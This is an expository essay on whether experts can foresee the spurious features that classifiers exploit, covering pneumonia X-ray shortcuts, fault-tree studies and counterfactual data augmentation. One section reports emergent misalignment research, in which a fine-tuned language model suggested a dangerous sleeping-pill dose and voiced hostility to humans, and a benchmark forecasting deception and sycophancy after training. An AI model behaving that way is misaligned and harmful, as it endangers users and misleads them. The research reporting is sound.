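# Whether experts can anticipate the spurious features and causal pathways that matter

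## What counterfactual oversight is and what it leaves untested

Counterfactual oversight uses subject experts to check a machine-learning model and sometimes to correct it. Most of these models are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as X-rays that do or do not show pneumonia. An expert changes one chosen property of an input and says whether the correct answer changes with it. The model then processes both versions, and the check is whether its outputs match the expert's answers.

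The method is meant to catch failures that ordinary testing misses. Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, so a model that has learned to tell two hospitals apart, rather than sick lungs from healthy ones, can do well on the test and badly in a third hospital. Changing one thing at a time can expose this, but only if somebody thought to change the thing the model relies on. The method's value therefore depends heavily on whether experts can think of the right things to change.

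### The procedure

Suppose a hospital group wants to use a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and asks a few radiologists to audit it first. The radiologists list the properties they think might mislead it: the patient's age and sex, and the brightness of the image.

1. The auditors choose a feature from the list, say brightness.
2. They take an X-ray and make a copy that is brighter and otherwise the same. A deliberate change of this kind is an *edit*; many papers call it a perturbation.
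3. An expert says whether the correct answer has changed. Brightening a picture does not cure pneumonia, so here it has not.
4. The auditors run the model on both versions and compare its outputs with the expert's answers.
5. They report how often the two disagree, or they add the edited image, with the expert's label, to the training data and train the model again.

Changing an image's brightness should not change the model's answer. But a model that called every patient healthy would pass an audit made up only of such edits, so auditors also need edits that should change the answer. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that makes these by adding synthetic disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the image's other features. Radiologists vetted its images before the developers used them for training.

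Experts sometimes answer neither yes nor no when asked whether an attribute should affect a model's response. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts for language models in which only a person's race or gender differed. In 1,737 pairs the two prompts called for the same response, in 379 they called for different responses, and in 466 both options were acceptable. Domain experts helped to write the policy behind these labels, but a language model applied it. The pairs compared only black with white or female with male, so a model could score perfectly on them and still respond badly to a user's age or dialect.

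Some counterfactual edits are hard to make. Changing an image's brightness takes a line of code, but nobody can change the patient's sex in an X-ray by hand. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a generative model to make such edits. It infers hidden variables that describe an image, replaces the recorded sex or scanner type, and generates the image again from the same hidden variables. This largely preserves the anatomy, but other features may also change.

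A shift in the model's output also needs to be compared with a baseline, because almost any edit to an image may move the score a little. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they swapped the laterality markers (the letters or tokens that show which side of the patient is which) between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the predictions significantly more than swapping the patches did. But they chose to swap the markers after already seeing them in heat maps of the influential image regions.

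### Where the method comes from

The training half of the method goes back to *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to revise film reviews to reverse the verdict, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One neural network of the time, trained on the original reviews, was 79.3% accurate on originals but 55.7% accurate on revised reviews. After training on both kinds, it reached 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. When two workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter on average, an early hint that one person's edit covers only some of what matters.

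Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits by experts to test models. The people who built a dataset list the phenomena it should capture, then edit test items accordingly, typically so that the correct answer changes. They do this without looking at a model's outputs, so that one model's quirks do not shape the test. Across ten language datasets, performance was up to 25% lower on the edited items. Later researchers automated much of the rewriting, partly because manual rewrites are costly and "prone to systematic omissions", as Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) put it in *CORE*. Omissions also matter in training. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that editing only some of the relevant features can stop a model from learning the others.

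### Robust features, spurious features and shortcuts

A *robust feature* is a property whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across the conditions of use, such as a cloudy area in the lung in the X-ray example. A *spurious feature* predicts the answer in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a model's reliance on a spurious feature. A spurious feature can be in the data without any model using it, and an audit tests whether a model does.

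The classifier in the example uses two shortcuts that the radiologists did not list: the marker that each hospital's technicians place in the corner of the image, and signs that the scanner was portable. Both come from a real study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Anything that identifies the hospital therefore predicts the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the hospital did so for 99.95% of the NIH images, and the metal token in the corner was among its strongest cues.

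Zech and colleagues showed that models like theirs use the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia, though they did not show directly that their model used the token. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. They measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). When both hospitals had the same rate of disease, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana, which would be unlikely if the model relied on the lungs alone.

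A *causal pathway* is a chain of causes through which a feature affects the correct answer or the model's output. Kaushik and colleagues call an association between a feature and the answer spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a causal path between the two. The association between portable scanners and pneumonia is spurious in this sense. Severe illness makes pneumonia more likely, and it also makes a patient too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The scanner type affects how the image looks, and so affects the model's output, but it does not cause pneumonia.

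The causal definition and the definition by stability can give different answers here. If every hospital reserves portable scanners for its sickest patients, the association holds everywhere, and a model that uses it may well generalise. Zech and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that such a model would have limited clinical use. The association also depends on that custom and would break down at a clinic that bought portable scanners for routine screening, so the portable scanner counts as spurious here. Such a change is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is applied to in use.

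*Coverage* is the share of important features, combinations and conditions that the tests include. If the example model's only spurious features are the hospital's marker and the portable scanner, then the radiologists' three tests had zero coverage of the important features, even though the tests were sensible.

### Anticipation and recognition

A poor understanding of X-rays probably does not explain why the radiologists failed. Any of them, if shown the marker and asked whether it bears on the diagnosis, would immediately say no. This is *recognition*, which means judging a feature to be spurious once somebody has shown it. *Anticipation* means naming a relevant feature before seeing evidence that the model uses it. An expert can fail completely at anticipation and have no trouble with recognition.

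Something close to this happened to Zech and colleagues. One of their networks separated portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text about the portable scanner. These features were prominent to the model, but "they only became apparent to us after manual image review", even though the team had set out to look for differences between hospitals. Nobody had asked the team to list such features in advance, so the episode illustrates the problem but doesn't measure foresight, which would need separate studies.

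The distinction matters because some procedures need only recognition. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which software alters an image until the classifier changes its output. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then says whether the feature that determines the correct label has changed. If it has not, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. The teacher never has to list spurious features but must be able to see what the software altered.

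### Four gaps

An audit that works from a list can miss a failure in four ways.

The list may omit the feature. Nobody wrote down the hospital's marker, so nobody edited it, and the audit didn't test whether the model relied on it. Gardner and colleagues expected such omissions with their own method: "We do not expect intuition, even of experts, to exhaustively reveal gaps."

A combination of features may go untried even when every feature in it is on the list. Suppose the radiologists do list both the marker and the portable scanner, but the model raises its score only when both are present. If they start from an image with neither, adding the marker alone or making the image look portable alone doesn't change the score, so both features pass. Only making both edits together would change it. An effect that appears only when two or more features take particular values together is an *interaction*,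 and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features allow ten single edits to an image, 45 double edits and 1,023 edits in all.

People cannot perceive or name some features. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found, in a sample of 100 NIH images, that on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the token would therefore not have hidden which hospital an image came from. The cues may lie in how each site acquires, processes or compresses its images. A radiologist would not anticipate such cues or recognize them when looking at one of these regions, which would look like an ordinary piece of an X-ray.

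A condition may also be absent from every test. Auditors edit images they already have, and those images reflect the practices of the places they come from. Zech and colleagues' model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana, where every patient was an outpatient. The Indiana figure is based on 39 cases of pneumonia and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885, but even 0.885 is well below 0.931.

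### Why passing every listed test does not bound the rest

It is tempting to think that a model which passes many tests must at least be unlikely to have large hidden faults. The example shows why this does not follow. Write the model's score as

score = a × (cloudiness of the lung) + b × (hospital's marker),

where a and b are the weights the model gives to each. Edits to age, sex and brightness leave both terms as they were, so the score does not move, whatever b is. A model with b = 0 and a model with an enormous b get identical, perfect results. The audit cannot tell them apart, although one is sound and the other will fail wherever the marker has a different relation to the disease.

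The same point holds for error rates. Suppose the tests represent a share c of the cases in actual use, and the model's error rate on those cases is 2%. Its error rate on the remaining cases can be anything from 0 to 100%. If c is 0.9, the overall error rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, a range that might be tolerable. But nobody knows c, because calculating it would require a full list of what matters, and auditors who had that list would have tested everything on it.

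Auditors cannot generalise from a few features as pollsters do from a few people, because pollsters sample at random and experts pick the features that come to mind. Those are quite likely the ones that the developers had already dealt with. Stammel and colleagues criticise standard robustness tests for this reason: changes of brightness and contrast resemble the random alterations that developers apply to images during training, so passing the tests can overstate a model's robustness. More generally, Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that a test can prove a fault but removes only one suspicion if the model passes. Testing on data from other hospitals only partly solves the problem, since DeGrave and colleagues found that some of their models' shortcuts, such as the positioning of the patient, also held in the outside data and inflated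 the score there.

Stammel and colleagues measured how far a listed test can stray from real performance, using pneumonia classifiers much like the one in the example. They trained 18 classifiers, each on X-rays from one of two scanner types, and tested each on real images from the other. Edits to brightness, contrast and similar properties consistently underestimated the drop in performance when models moved to one of the scanners, and missed the improvement when they moved to the other. Across the 18 models, the best of these simple edits had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change in performance, compared with 0.93 for edits that simulated the new scanner. The 18 results are not fully independent, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the difference is large. However, to make the better edits, the team had to know that the scanner would change and train their generator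 on images from the new one.

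## How well experts foresee what will matter

Stammel and colleagues knew that the scanner would change, but experts in an ordinary audit have to guess what will change and decide when their list is long enough. In the 1970s, psychologists studied a closely related judgement, whether a list of possible causes is complete, and found people surprisingly bad at it. The evidence on AI researchers is newer and more limited. Most of it concerns how language models behave after further training, not shortcuts in classifiers, so it applies to the radiologists' problem only by analogy.

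### Judging whether a list is complete

In the classic experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980, *Facts vs. Fears*) describe the design and report the figures. The full tree had six named branches and a catch-all category, "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, and another saw a version without the starting-system, ignition and mischief branches. Both groups were told that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused.

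The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. These are the average estimates, in per cent:

| Category | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
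| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "All other" if nobody had overlooked the missing branches | | 46.8 | | 44.1 |

Students with the full tree put 39.0% of failures under the three branches that the other group never saw. If the other group had allowed for those branches, their "all other problems" would have grown by 39.0 points. It grew by 6.2, about a sixth of that, and they assigned the rest to the branches they could see. Another group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They put 22.7% under "all other problems", compared with the 61.1% needed to match the full-tree group.

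Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Their figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better than that, moving about two-fifths of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with one-sixth for the students. With so few mechanics, the difference could be partly luck, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found something similar. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. So expertise probably helps, but an expert's feeling that a list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

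The experiment is a limited guide to audits. Participants didn't have to write a list, so it measures how well people notice gaps in someone else's. The closest match in an audit is a radiologist who reviews and approves a colleague's list of spurious features. The researchers also compared each group's estimates with another group's, not with records of real breakdowns.

How far the result applies to people who write their own lists depends on why it happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Roughly, people may not think of causes the diagram omits (availability), may assign an omitted cause to a remaining heading (ambiguity), or may trust the diagram's maker to have included everything important (credibility). Radiologists who write their own list have no diagram-maker to trust, so they would do much better if credibility were the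 only explanation. If the cause is that unlisted things do not come to mind, writing the list themselves would not solve the problem.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A short list of spurious features would leave shortcuts untested and, if readers of an audit react the same way, would also make the model look safer to them.

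### Why long experience may not help

People tend to judge an event as likely when they can easily think of examples, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of the League of Women Voters judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths that newspapers reported from each cause, although newspapers may follow public concern as well as shape it. By the same logic, an auditor who has read about hospital markers will list them, and may rate them above a less memorable feature that does more damage. The heuristic also limits what people expect of new conditions. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of flood plains, which attributes poor flood control partly to people's inability "to conceptualize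 floods that have never occurred".

Experts have more examples to draw on, but these help only if they are the right ones. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed this research for people who assess safety-critical software. He gives three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the expert must have seen a large and fair sample of similar problems, must have learned the correct solutions, and must have information that bears on the answer. Radiologists may well meet all three when reading X-rays, but they are unlikely to meet them when predicting what a neural network will pick up from X-rays, because hardly anyone has watched many classifiers fail and then found out why.

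Experts are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Strigini expects them to be fairly reliable at spotting errors in a design, since they look for cues that have signalled trouble before, but a missing item gives no such cue. An expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees from the past, and will catch a gap only if it resembles one they have learned to recognise.

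Strigini warns that his choice of sources favours a pessimistic view of human judgement. He also argues that an expert who predicts that a system will fall short of a very high standard deserves more trust than one who predicts that it will meet it, because the expert is more likely to have seen failures of that kind than to have verified near-perfect reliability. By the same reasoning, a radiologist's suspicion that a model is reading the marker is worth testing, but auditors learn little from the radiologist's failure to think of anything else it might be using.

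### What engineers missed

Nuclear, aviation and civil engineers have been listing hazards for much longer than machine-learning auditors have, and their failures show what kinds of things such lists leave out. Several of the cases that Slovic and colleagues collected involved familiar parts and familiar dangers. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The designers presumably knew that fires happen and that cables burn, but they had treated the systems as independent and missed the dependency between them. Similarly, the designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

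In another of their examples, dams and levees made floods rarer but also gave people a false sense of security and encouraged building on the flood plain. The damage per flood rose so much that the average yearly loss increased. Doctors might similarly change their behaviour after a hospital installs a classifier, and edits to old X-rays could not reveal this problem.

These anecdotes are about failures, so they cannot show what share of hazards engineers usually catch. When engineers listed a hazard and prevented it, there was no disaster to write about.

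An experiment with a known outcome is a fairer test. Slovic and colleagues describe one in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors were independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers had similar training and worked on the same problem, and one embankment is a small sample. Still, the engineers had an advantage over an auditor who lists spurious features, because they knew what quantity they were predicting.

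### Did experts foresee emergent misalignment?

The best-known claim that AI researchers failed to foresee something concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model behaves badly in many situations after narrow training. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned a model (trained it further, on a small dataset) to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also behaved badly on many prompts unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who felt bored.

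Some readers replied that they would have expected a model trained to harm its users in one way to harm them in others. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, argues that most of these readers were misdescribing what they had thought beforehand. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the paper, gave a better answer by pointing out that his team had asked people beforehand what they expected.

Before publication, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, which Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduces, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's mentions of Hitler and its hostility to humans. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Evans called the exercise "a little survey"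 and said he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result.

The design guards well against hindsight bias, because the respondents did not know which results were real. It was also an easier test than anticipation, since respondents only had to find the outcome plausible when they read it, not think of it themselves, and apparently they still did not. The main weakness is selection. The team surveyed people about a result it already knew was surprising, so the survey cannot show how often experts are surprised. Evans's accounts of the survey are also not independent, because Evans helped run it.

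It is also somewhat unclear what the right prediction would have been. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein on 12 downloadable (open-weight) models, which found the effect consistently in only two, both among the largest. Measured rates also change substantially when different judges score the same outputs. A prediction of no effect, though wrong for the original paper's best-known model, might have been correct for many others.

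### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Since then, researchers have tried to predict such failures before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions from 17 language models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given behaviour, by more than harmless training would. The researchers found the answers by training the models and then giving them multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned option.

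The forecasters were tested on 426 cases that combined the five most capable models with datasets held out from the forecaster's training. The behaviour increased in 95 of these cases. AUROC is another name for AUC, the measure used in the pneumonia study, so a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
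| Best of 17 leading language models, shown 100 training examples | 0.653 |
| An open-weight model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three leading models, also shown how weaker models had turned out | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A leading model given the four signals described below | 0.785 |
| A formula fitted to past outcomes, using the same four signals | 0.801 |

Reading the data was therefore not enough, even for very capable models. On a version of the test in which half the answers were yes, two of the newest models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 48.8% and 51.0%, about the same as guessing. The fitted formula scored 69.7%.

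The formula works as follows. One language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on anything corrupting in them. Another then scores how coherently the data push a model towards each of the 16 behaviours. The formula combines four numbers, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

log-odds of an increase = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

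Here α is how often the behaviour increased in earlier training runs, γ is the dataset's score for that behaviour, B is the dataset's highest score for any behaviour, and b is how often the model already behaved that way. For a case that is average in every respect, the formula gives a probability of about 12%. If B and γ both rise by one standard deviation, as they usually do together, the probability rises to about 48%. The formula gives more weight to whether the data are broadly corrupting (B) than to whether they match the behaviour being predicted (γ).

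Chen and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The formula scored 0.134. They compare this with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. But the behaviour increased in only 22% of cases, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. The formula clearly beats that too, though by a smaller margin. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits of the models and datasets.

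This does not overturn the survey, because Chen and colleagues tested language models and formulas, not human forecasters. They also named all 16 behaviours in advance and left the prediction of unknown ones to future work. They designed B to capture what earlier researchers had learned about emergent misalignment, that a model may take on a generally bad character, and they could do so only after someone had discovered the phenomenon by accident.

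Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity while processing the test questions before fine-tuning could also predict how well the model would score on them after fine-tuning. Useful evidence can evidently exist before training even when experts cannot see it by reading the data. Qureshi similarly writes, in introducing her interview with Evans, that the training data in one of his team's examples would have passed "even a very thorough safety audit".

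Records of past outcomes seem to have made the difference here. The formula learned from 2,336 earlier cases, and its accuracy levelled off after about 1,000. These cases fit Strigini's conditions well because they are a large sample of similar problems with known answers. A hospital group cannot assemble a comparable sample on its own, but regulators or developers might eventually do so if they kept systematic records of which shortcuts turned up in which classifiers.

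How a developer should use a forecast is less clear. Chen and colleagues used theirs to remove suspicious examples from a public set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They then trained four models on the remaining examples. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased less in all four than in models trained on the full set. In longer simulated conversations with one of the four models, misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the remaining examples and by 0.13 after training on the full set, a difference within the margin of error.

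### What might help people list more

The best argument for checklists and taxonomies is that if people overlook a cause because its heading is missing, supplying the heading should make them consider it. The car experiment supports this. Students who saw headings for the starting system, the ignition and mischief attributed 39% of all failures to those causes, while students who didn't see the headings seem to have mostly forgotten them. In the pneumonia audit, a heading such as "how the image was taken" might have led the radiologists to consider the portable scanner.

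However, experts who rely on a checklist inherit its gaps. Chen and colleagues took their 16 behaviours mainly from documents by AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the list reflects what those companies had already seen or worried about. Strigini similarly argues that in engineering, working methodically through a list can catch flaws that an expert relying on intuition would overlook, but an omission from the list undermines the whole procedure.

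Telling people that a list is incomplete does not seem to help much. The students in the car experiment were told this in their instructions and still gave "all other problems" far too small a percentage. The experiment also casts some doubt on the premortem, a popular exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The students and mechanics were already reasoning about cars that had failed to start, and this did not bring the missing branches to mind. But they had to divide up percentages rather than think up causes, and a team that must write an explanation may search harder.

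Training people to be less sure of themselves has a modest effect. Slovic and colleagues gave one group a lecture on probability and overconfidence before asking which of two causes of death was more common. When these people put the odds that they were right at 50 to 1 or more, they were right 83% of the time, slightly more often than people who had not heard the lecture. They should have been right at least 98% of the time. A more cautious expert may look for longer, but being cautious doesn't tell them which feature they have missed.

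Pooling lists that experts have written separately probably helps more, provided the experts overlook different things. Suppose five radiologists each name 40% of the features that matter. If each feature independently has a 40% chance of occurring to each radiologist, the combined list will contain about 92% of the features. Suppose instead that half the features are fairly obvious, and each radiologist has an 80% chance of naming each one, while the other half occur to nobody. Each list still contains 40% of the features on average, but the combined list can't contain more than 50%, however many radiologists contribute.

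Real panels probably fall between these cases. The workers who revised film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues mostly edited different places, which suggests that people notice different things. But the seven engineers all missed. Adding people with different experience, such as the technicians who place the markers, should therefore help more than adding another radiologist, because they are less likely to overlook the same things as the radiologists already on the panel.

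Experts may also be better at foreseeing the general source of a problem than its details. Zech and colleagues suspected from the start that differences between hospitals would matter, though they did not foresee the inverted colours or the scanner text. That suspicion let them design a test of the harm without knowing which marks in the image identified each hospital.

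## What happens when only some features are edited

When experts' edits are used only to test a model, a feature missing from their list leaves a fault undetected but does not create one. Training on the edits, however, can make the model worse than using no edits if the list is incomplete. Joshi and He explained why in 2021 and found the effect in language models of that time.

Their example comes from natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence turns entailment into contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". If every edit in the training data changes the verb, a model can classify all the pairs correctly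 from the verb alone, without learning that numbers matter. A model trained on ordinary sentences might have learned to use both verbs and numbers.

### Why a robust feature can come to look spurious

Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of features:

robust features = y × μr + noise

spurious features = y × μs + noise

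Here μr and μs are the average values of the features when y is +1. Both groups of features correlate with the label in the training data, so a regression that predicts y from them gives weight to both. A robust model would ignore the spurious features.

An edit is a vector that the expert adds to an example. The ideal edit adds −2y × μr to the robust features, which moves them from the average of one class to the average of the other, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The edited copy gets the opposite label. Each pair then has the same spurious features under both labels, so across the training set these features carry no information about the label. The regression therefore gives them a weight of zero, which produces the robust model.

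In the pneumonia example, radiologists could in principle stop a model from using the hospital's marker by editing only the signs of disease, without ever thinking of the marker. But they would have to edit every sign that matters. If they edit one sign of pneumonia and leave another alone, the second sign, like the marker, stays the same within each pair while the label flips. The edited data then don't distinguish that sign from the marker, and the regression gives both a weight of zero.

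With this method, experts therefore no longer have to foresee what might mislead a model, but they do have to list everything that makes an answer correct. They probably know more about what makes an answer correct, and there is some evidence that people's edits fall on features that matter. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) reports that adding noise to the passages people had edited hurt models more than adding noise elsewhere, though this does not show that the edits cover everything that matters.

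### A worked example

Let μr and μs each have length 1, and let all the noise have variance 1. Let a be the squared length of the part of μr that belongs to the edited features, so that a is the share of the robust signal that the experts edited. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the robust model's output, on data where the spurious features are pure noise. Without edits the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits it is

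(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The last column of this table gives the share of cases in which each model's output would have the correct sign.

| Training data | Error | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All robust features edited | 0 | 84% |
| 80% of the robust signal edited (a = 0.8) | 0.056 | 81% |
| No edits | 0.167 | 76% |
| 25% of the robust signal edited (a = 0.25) | 0.300 | 69% |

Editing a quarter of the signal is worse than editing nothing, and editing four-fifths is better. The break-even point is a = 0.5.

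Joshi and He give a higher break-even point, about 0.767, but their proof wrongly treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. The noise in the two is independent, but both depend on the label, so they are correlated. Leaving out their covariance gives an error of 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a. Restoring it changes the last term to 2a/(1 + a), and the expression simplifies to the formula above. Under either version, the same one of the two incomplete sets in the table does harm.

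A separate derivation supports the lower figure. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the effect "myopia" and measures it by the angle between a model's weights and the robust model's. With the same lengths and variances, its formulas also cross at a = 0.5.

The break-even point falls as the shortcut gets stronger. By the same algebra, it is 1/(1 + s), where s is the squared length of μs (1 in the example). Experts must edit 80% of the robust signal before the edits help if the shortcut is weak (s = 0.25), but only 20% if it is strong (s = 4). Incomplete edits are therefore most dangerous when the shortcut is weak and the model had little wrong with it.

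The effect of incomplete edits also depends on how the spurious feature behaves when the model is in use. The example assumes that the feature becomes useless, but it could become misleading. If its relation to the label reverses, the error without edits rises from 0.167 to 0.389, while the error with a quarter of the signal edited stays at 0.300, so the edits that increased error in the first case now reduce it.

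### The experiments of 2021

Real sentences have no μr, so Joshi and He used types of edit as a stand-in for robust features. They took inference examples that crowd workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues and sorted the edits into six types. Then they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 original examples and 700 edited copies, all with the same type of edit. The baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The figures below are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs.

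| Type of edit in the test (number of test items) | Trained on unedited data | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words (406) | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Inserting words (376) | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Replacing phrases (640) | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Changing numbers or quantities (206) | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
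| Adding or removing a negation (80) | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deleting words (250) | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it on negations by 14. Phrase replacement was the main exception to this pattern. Models trained on it beat the baseline on three of the other five types, probably because replacing a phrase can include many smaller changes, but their accuracy on quantities and negations still fell slightly.

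The 14-point drop is about 11 of only 80 test items, but scores also fell on larger test sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of training data, models trained on insertions still scored lower than the baseline on negations (57.8% against 66.8%). The harm from word replacement did not recur in the new samples, where models trained on word replacements beat the baseline on all six types.

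The results were milder for question answering, where the task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Of the 9,427 training examples, 683 were edited copies. Training on negations raised accuracy on negations from 62.6% to 72.9% and lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by only two or three points. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested.

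One likely reason is the share of edited examples, which was 7% here and 50% in the inference experiment. When Joshi and He enlarged the inference training set to 7,000 examples and made 10% of them edited copies, the harm largely disappeared. Models trained on insertions then scored 77.3% on negations, the same as the baseline. This is roughly what the linear model predicts. If a share q of the training data consists of edited copies, an unedited feature keeps 1 − 2q of its original covariance with the label, which is nothing at 50% and four-fifths at 10%. Spurious features keep the same fraction, so reducing the share of edited copies preserves the shortcuts that the edits were supposed to remove as much as it preserves the signs that the experts forgot.

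Using more types of edit avoids that trade-off. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples, started with insertions alone and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from other kinds of text, rose as they added types. Collecting more edits of the usual kind helped less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave higher MNLI accuracy than the same amount of edited data, which suggests that the workers kept making the same sorts of changes. With the larger dataset, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on edits and 73.8% without them. Fan and colleagues, however, found that edited data generally beat an equal amount of unedited data on the same task.

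### Biases that come from the editors

Editors' habits can also strengthen a shortcut or add a new one. The easiest way to make a sentence contradict another is to insert "not", and a model may then learn that "not" means contradiction. The original inference data already had this bias, and Joshi and He found that the crowd workers' edits made it stronger by raising the share of contradictions among sentences with a negation word. On sentences that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, models were 63.3% accurate after training on unedited data and 55.7% accurate after training on the edited data. On a second, artificial test of the same bias, accuracy was 57.5% and 49.6%, respectively.

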